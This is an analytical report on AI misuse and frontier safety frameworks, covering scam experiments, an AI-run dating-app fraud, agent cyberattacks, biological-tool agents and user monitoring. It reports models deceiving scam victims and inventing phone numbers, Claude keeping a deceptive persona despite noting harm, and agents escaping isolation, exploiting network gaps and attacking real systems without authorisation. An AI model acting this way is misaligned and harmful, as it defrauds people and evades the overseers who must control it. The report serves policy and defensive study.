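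The difference in compliance is only about six people. By a rough calculation, it would be statistically significant only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the agent. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The trust scores are better evidence that an agent can keep up a convincing friendship for a week. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages are harmless in themselves.

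### A scam that costs a few cents

A November 2026 experiment by Squire, of the security company F-Secure, suggests that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to simpler scams. Squire had ten current models play a seller who offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.

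Of the 1,200 conversations, 61% ended with the buyer paying in advance. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment, less than 0.1% of the smaller fee, $35. Squire used no jailbreak. The table shows seven of the ten models, each with 120 conversations.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
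| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 would score about the same on a test that counted only refusals, although buyers lost money to GPT more than three times as often. Opus usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. The guarded buyers, who wanted a way to trace the seller, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Kimi gave these buyers an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and they paid in all of them.

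The buyers were also models, which were instructed to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation, so these rates are weak evidence of how often people would pay. The seller's instructions also never said that the furniture would not arrive. A model could have thought the job was an honest sale with a badly designed payment policy, and some reasoned that they did intend to deliver. That doesn't explain the invented phone numbers, and it fits poorly with the 133 conversations in which the seller recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway.

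Tests of what models tell fraudsters are much more reassuring. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models scripted questions about romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft. Of 20,088 responses, 88.5% were refusals or contained nothing more usable than generic information. Models altered to remove their safeguards produced ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for all the models together. The AISI team used only basic jailbreaks and relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find. The tests did not include agents, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026).

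These results are compatible, because fraudsters rarely lack information. The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied already had scripts, training and fake investment sites that cost about $200. They most needed people to send the messages. Fraud is therefore an unusually clear case of execution uplift with little information uplift, and a test that measures only information uplift would miss most of the danger.

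### The dating apps of April 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a business that met this need with AI. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for many of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 169,000 a day. If a human worker could write 500 messages in a shift, the studio would have needed about 340 workers a day to match that.

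The studio still needed paid workers for about a quarter of the profiles. They made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The studio paid the workers by the message, call or follow.

No single exchange revealed the deception. Claude's instructions read like those for an ordinary companion app, whose customers know they are talking to a character. The app's advertising promised real people, and users bought coins in the app to keep chatting, but the conversations showed neither fact. An affectionate message that was part of the fraud here could be harmless in an honest app.

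The instructions told the personas never to admit that they were automated, which might have aroused suspicion, though an honest role-playing app could have a similar rule. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Better behaviour within a conversation could therefore have protected some users, but exposing the whole scheme required evidence from outside the conversations, such as the number of personas, the linked accounts and the apps' marketing.

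Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies, but did not report how much money users lost. It is also unclear how common such operations are. Fintech News Singapore's *The Rise of Agentic AI in Cyber Fraud and Scams* reports that INTERPOL warned in March 2026 of criminals' growing use of agents, and that 80% of organisations surveyed by BioCatch said an AI agent had attacked them. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and a bank often can't tell whether an attacker used an agent or an ordinary script.

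### Harassment by agents

There is much less evidence about harassment. AgentHarm's harassment tasks involve no real victims. The nearest real case did not start with a malicious user. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, AISI found in July 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The incident suggests that an agent can keep up a campaign against a real person, as a harasser would want.

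Agents could help harassers a great deal, since time is the main limit on tormenting someone every day. But no public study measures how much time an agent would save or how often harassers use one. Financial loss figures would not help much either, because the main damage is fear and isolation. Under OpenAI's definition, campaigns that drove victims out of their jobs and homes would count only if they affected thousands of people, and perhaps not even then, because the definition doesn't say whether psychological harm can be a grave injury.

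### What including fraud would achieve

The best reason to include fraud is that a developer's single decision to release a model can enable thousands of criminals who act separately. Suppose each of the 25,000 people on the dating apps lost $100, and the studio found as many new users every two weeks. The studio would take $65 million a year. About 3,000 such businesses would together take $200 billion a year, although none alone would come close to causing a catastrophe. Developers who assess one attacker at a time would miss this combined harm.

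Three thousand businesses would be competing for the same lonely people, so this total is probably out of reach for dating apps alone. The argument is stronger for all fraud combined. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a projection that losses from scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves will reach $7.6 billion in six major markets by 2028. Even a large increase on that would be far below OpenAI's threshold.

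Another reason is that the ability to deceive people is useful in more serious crimes. Heiding and colleagues cite estimates that 70 to 80% of cyberattacks involve some manipulation of people. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy but does not formally track it, and its definition of that capability includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI therefore still regards deception as a possible step in a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues lacked a measure of the ability to deceive people, and regular fraud tests could supply one, whether or not fraud itself counted as catastrophic.

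Fraud also gives developers early and frequent evidence of how attackers get around safeguards, because fraudsters try every day. Biological attacks are so rare that developers have to guess. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different tasks and rotated its access through resellers. The covert platform for virologists used similar methods, so what a developer learns about detecting linked accounts in one case could help with the other. The lessons have limits, because a terrorist may need to succeed only once, rather than profit from thousands of small successes as a fraudster can.

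### Reasons to keep fraud out

OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic likewise wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Fraud is so common that reviewing cases such as suspicious dating profiles could easily take up most of a safety team's time, leaving less for finding the rare customer who is asking about a virus.

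A fraud threshold would also be hard to set. GPT-4o could already carry out some phone scams in 2024, and in Squire's experiment several open models were among the most willing sellers. A threshold low enough to cover current risks would include nearly every capable model, even ones anyone can download. A developer would then have to apply strong safeguards to every release, with no way to distinguish the more dangerous models.

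Squire offers a scale on which a model gets one point for each of the four buyer personalities that pays in at least 60% of conversations. Kimi scored 4, six other models scored 3, and Grok and Opus scored 0. But with 30 conversations per personality, each payment rate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The scale also mixes ability with willingness. Capability thresholds are supposed to measure what a model could do if an attacker removed its refusals, and Grok's score of 0 shows only that it refused.

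Another objection is that the law and other companies already deal with fraud. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to deceive someone dishonestly for gain, whatever tool the fraudster uses. Squire points out that a working marketplace scam needs a listing, an account that moderators don't remove and a way to move the money. If these are the bottlenecks, marketplaces and banks are better placed to stop the scam than the model's developer, and their defences work equally well against human scammers. Kapoor and colleagues wanted risk assessments to take existing defences like these into account.

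AI can strengthen some of these defences. In Heiding and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make an inbox unusable. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models to revise their emails until they escape detection. Defenders can also send agents to pose as victims and collect information about scammers, but according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, scammers are likely to respond with agents that screen out the impostors.

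Existing law is also poorly enforced. Gressel and colleagues report that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams. Raiding compounds is one of the few methods that work against the gangs, but police would have much less to raid if a gang replaced its workers with AI agents. The gang would also have less reason to traffic people, though this would not help the victims of the fraud.

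### Usage policies and threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban fraud in their usage policies, look for it after release and publish some of the cases they find, but keep it outside the frameworks that can delay a release. This suits fraud because it is hard to recognise from a model's abilities and easier to recognise from an account's behaviour. Governments can divide the work in a similar way. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a criminal misuse programme that covers impersonation scams and social engineering, with tests of agents planned.

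This approach is weak because it depends on what each company chooses to do. A capability framework commits a developer to run certain tests and act on the results. A usage policy usually doesn't specify how quickly the company must detect a fraud, how many victims are too many or what it has to publish. In the dating-app case, at least 25,000 people had talked to the personas before Anthropic shut down the accounts.

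Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring this kind of monitoring and making AI companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Liability would give companies a financial reason to monitor more closely. But victims would have to show which model was used to deceive them, and Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely identify the model. The dating apps used models from several companies, so a court would also have to decide how much of the loss to assign to each company.

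A developer could make firmer commitments without calling fraud a catastrophe. It could publish the results of a test like Squire's with every release, scoring them by what happens to the victim's money and using the same buyer model each time to keep them comparable. It could also promise to investigate any customer whose software talks to thousands of people under instructions to deny being an AI. This would also flag some honest companion apps, but their makers could clear themselves by showing the developer what they tell their users.

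## How the frameworks stand at the end of 2026

OpenAI's frameworks contain thresholds for models that carry out cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy does not, even though Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of attackers delegating such attacks to a model. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in April 2026, has four thresholds, none for cyber misuse. The changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3, the latter from late May, do not add one.

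The table shows where each company's thresholds mention a model doing the work itself, and what happens when a model crosses them. OpenAI's tiers come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation of its approach.

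| Threshold | Does the definition mention the model doing the work? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | No, the model helps people with basic technical training | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, security controls |
| Anthropic: new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | No, the model helps attackers such as expert-backed teams | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on detection |
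| Anthropic: sabotage | Yes, mainly by models at work inside AI companies | A published account of the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Yes, the model replaces or greatly speeds up large research teams | Security research, logging of AI development, tests of alignment and safeguards, outside review |
| OpenAI: cyber, Tier 2 | Yes, automation is the example given | Safeguards before release |
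| OpenAI: cyber, Tier 3 | Yes, in both parts of the definition | Safeguards before release and during development |
| OpenAI: CBRN, Tier 2 | No, the model assists a novice | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: CBRN, Tier 3 | Yes, in one of two parts | Safeguards before release and during development |

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds could cover execution uplift, since an agent that did an attacker's computer work would presumably count as "help". But Anthropic mentions neither tools nor automation in them. Autonomy appears only in the other two thresholds. The split was similar in 2023, when Anthropic classed most of its tests of a model's ability to act under autonomy.

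The research threshold comes closest to covering execution uplift. It applies to models that could do the work of large, top-tier teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and Anthropic gives weapons development as one example. A government that wanted a new weapon would value such a model for the labour it saved. For now, Anthropic tests only for the ability to do AI research, which it considers easier to assess and a likely strength of AI systems. The help that a small group like the Yemeni rocket cell got from using Claude in place of a few software engineers would fall far below the threshold in any case.

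Version 3 of the policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are broader. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. This wording isn't limited to biology, so read literally it covers a sufficiently catastrophic cyberattack. At the research threshold, the same recommendation extends to teams backed by the most powerful states.

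Anthropic expects to meet the first of these recommendations but does not guarantee it, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That could well happen, but Anthropic's position means it has not promised to provide the policy's broadest protection against misuse.

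Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to publish Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, its threat models and its safeguards fit together. Anthropic can assess cyber misuse in these reports even though it has no threshold for it. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, request an outside review of the reports. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

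Anthropic does more about cyberattacks than its thresholds require. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that safeguards on its Mythos models greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on them. But Anthropic could weaken these safeguards without breaking any commitment tied to a threshold.

### OpenAI's tiers and the unfinished rewrite

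OpenAI's new framework describes automated attacks in more detail than the Preparedness Framework did. Its examples for cyber Tier 2 include increasing the volume of existing attacks and running campaigns that are either long and stealthy or short and aggressive. The ShinyHunters affiliate's campaign, in which agents collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours, fits the short, aggressive type well. The new framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which now includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

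The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is unclear. A Tier 1 model may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies", and most of the attacks seen in 2026 used known methods. If an agent does most of the work in such an attack while a person supervises, OpenAI could call that assistance (Tier 1) or the removal of a bottleneck (Tier 2). Only Tier 2 corresponds to a level at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards.

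Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had to decide in August 2026, after determining on August 7 that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 and released the model two days later.

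In less than four weeks, OpenAI chose safeguards for its first Critical model, tested them and judged them sufficient. It could build on cyber safeguards that it had strengthened with each release since February, when it first deployed a model that it treated as High. But the framework gave outsiders no earlier standard for checking that judgment.

One of the safeguards was better refusal training. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, so refusals are more useful when OpenAI tracks them. If ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. If OpenAI closed the account after the third refusal, the chance of any success before then would fall to about 23%. The real figures will differ, because jailbreaks tend to succeed or fail together and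 attackers open new accounts.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would also change the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models "approaching or reaching the critical thresholds" in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gave the same reason and also cited the breach. The 2023 date is accurate for the idea of a Critical level but much less so for the High cyber threshold, which OpenAI rewrote in 2025 to cover attackers who want to scale up.

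OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is milder. In it, the company promises to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Nearly everything else in the announcement is about training, such as isolating models from the internet, monitoring their reasoning and gathering evidence that they behave as intended. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. These measures address models that act without permission, so the revised framework may change little about how OpenAI treats malicious customers.

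OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety arguments before training continues. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards at every stage from training to release.

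### Agents that run biological software

Neither company's biological thresholds deal clearly with an agent that does part of the work for a novice. OpenAI's Tier 2 definition is broad enough to include such an agent, since it covers any "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat. But its examples are all about information, such as expert-level answers or help with troubleshooting. Automation appears at Tier 3, where the model has to complete the whole cycle by itself.

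Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* covers the overlap between AI agents and the specialised AI programs that biologists increasingly use to design and analyse biological material. Users usually have to choose the right program, prepare the inputs, write scripts, run the program from a command line and interpret technical output. They may also have to run several programs in sequence. An agent could do all of this for someone who has never learned how.

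The Forum's main point is that an agent can make misuse easier without advancing biology. The programs already exist, but most people lack the expertise to use them. If an agent supplies that expertise by operating the software, the user gains execution uplift.

There is some evidence that agents can do such work. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. That looks like progress since July 2025, when ChatGPT agent could not get a biological design program running, though the tasks and tools were different.

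The Forum also warns that agents may weaken the controls on restricted programs. An agent might rebuild some of a program's functions from published papers and open software, or restore abilities that the program's makers deliberately removed. According to another RAND study the Forum cites, from July 2026, safeguards built into individual programs are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. An agent that can repair faulty code can probably also delete the few lines that check who is using the program.

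Agents could also help experts design something worse than existing threats, which the Forum calls raising the ceiling of harm. An agent might do this by searching many possible designs or coordinating several programs, but it would have to contribute something that a skilled team could not easily do itself. This is more demanding than helping a beginner run existing software, and the Forum offers less evidence for it.

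The brief is explicitly preliminary. Most of its claims are about what agents "may" do, and it does not estimate how much more likely an attack becomes. The Forum cites RAND's 2024 trial to support its claim that agents could make a biological threat easier to carry out in practice, but the trial tested chatbots without tools and so provides no evidence about agents. A design on a computer still has to be made into a physical substance, so the Forum also wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

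The Forum advises developers to test models and biological programs together. It notes that the industry already sees evaluations for agents as a near-term priority, citing a July 2026 document from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. It also recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code and data access instead of appearing in any single exchange.

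### From filtering answers to checking users

In 2023 developers mainly tried to recognise dangerous requests and withhold the answers. This works badly for dual-use research, which could serve medicine or a weapon. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's September report as saying that sophisticated attackers know AI companies are watching and use the nature of biology to "maintain a kind of 'plausible deniability' about their research".

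The requests behind such a project can be ordinary. A user might ask for a summary of some papers on a virus, then for help with a statistical script, and a week later for advice on why a cell culture keeps dying. Any of these could come from a student. The combination of requests, who is asking, and what they do next could distinguish a weapons project, but even this evidence may be ambiguous. The virologists on the covert platform that Anthropic banned in May were doing work that could make a virus more dangerous, but some researchers do such work to prepare for natural outbreaks.

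An invented example shows how much more a company can learn from a user's pattern of requests than from a single request. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a model about biology is an attacker, and a classifier flags 60% of the attacker's requests and 5% of everyone else's. The chance that a single flagged request came from an attacker is only about 0.12%. If the company instead looked at 20 requests from each user and investigated anyone with at least eight flags, it would catch about 98% of the attackers, and about 97% of the users it investigated would be attackers.

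The example assumes an honest user's flags are independent, but for many experts they won't be. A vaccine researcher who works on dangerous viruses might set off the classifier as often as an attacker does. Watching that researcher for longer doesn't help, because more requests only produce more flags. The company needs information from outside the conversation, such as the researcher's employer and the purpose of the project.

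OpenAI gives vetted people access to stronger abilities through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI's November document counts both programmes among its safeguards because they narrow the group in which an attacker could hide. Anthropic similarly exempts trusted users from some of its classifiers. It had planned this kind of access in October 2024, with checks on whether the customer was trustworthy and the intended use beneficial.

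An attacker can also defeat the method in the example by spreading 20 requests over 20 accounts, so that each has at most one flag. To counter this, OpenAI investigates afterwards as well as blocking requests as they arrive. 日本時事新聞 reports that AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or the copying of OpenAI's models, and can combine information from several accounts. For Astra, OpenAI also gave its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model itself refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from anyone flagged as a possible risk.

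Companies still use filters. The broadcaster WDBO reports that Anthropic's latest models have stronger restrictions on biological research that could also be used to make weapons. Filters are still the only safeguard that can act before a model gives its first dangerous answer. A verification programme lets a company make its filters stricter for the general public without shutting out every legitimate specialist.

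Safeguards still hinder some legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Losing that work harms security at a time when attackers are using agents to find forgotten weaknesses faster. A small hospital may need the help more than a large security company does, and may find it harder to get through the vetting.

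Verification also makes an approved account more valuable to steal. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen API keys, and a key stolen from a vetted defender would give the thief stronger abilities and a reputation for legitimate hacking. Companies therefore still have to watch what verified users do. But a company that monitors them by counting refusals could miss a customer like the covert virology platform, which sent its riskiest requests to a less restrictive model.

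### Breaches without an attacker

Nobody ordered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it would look like a serious case of misuse if a person had. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but used an internal software service as a message board. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist told reporters.

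A similar but smaller incident followed on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI has also disclosed that a model in training got around the access controls of a government statistics site.

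A misuse threat model is of little use for such incidents, because there is no actor to profile and nobody whose abilities without the model could serve as a baseline. Yet the model draws on the same abilities that would make it useful to a criminal. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI therefore treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as two routes to the same severe harm, and requires safeguards against both. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* classifies a break-in that a customer orders as cyber offence, but one that a model undertakes by itself can fall under loss of control, which includes conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it.

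Some safeguards work on both routes. A monitor can stop an agent from entering a system without permission whether a person directed it to or it acted on its own initiative. Training can also help. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But this result is weak evidence about misuse, because a model that respects limits when nobody wants it to break them may still help a person who does.

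The two categories become hard to separate when a person gives an agent a vague goal. In the attack in Argentina, the attacker named the victim and left the method to the agent, which is plainly misuse. But if a customer asks an agent to find out everything it can about a competitor's prices, and it breaks into the competitor's network, the customer may have hoped for that or may be horrified. As agents need fewer instructions, attackers will find it easier to leave the incriminating part unsaid and blame the model afterwards. A provider with records of the customer's earlier requests might be able to tell whether the customer intended the break-in, but if the agent ran on the customer's own computer, the customer could delete those records.
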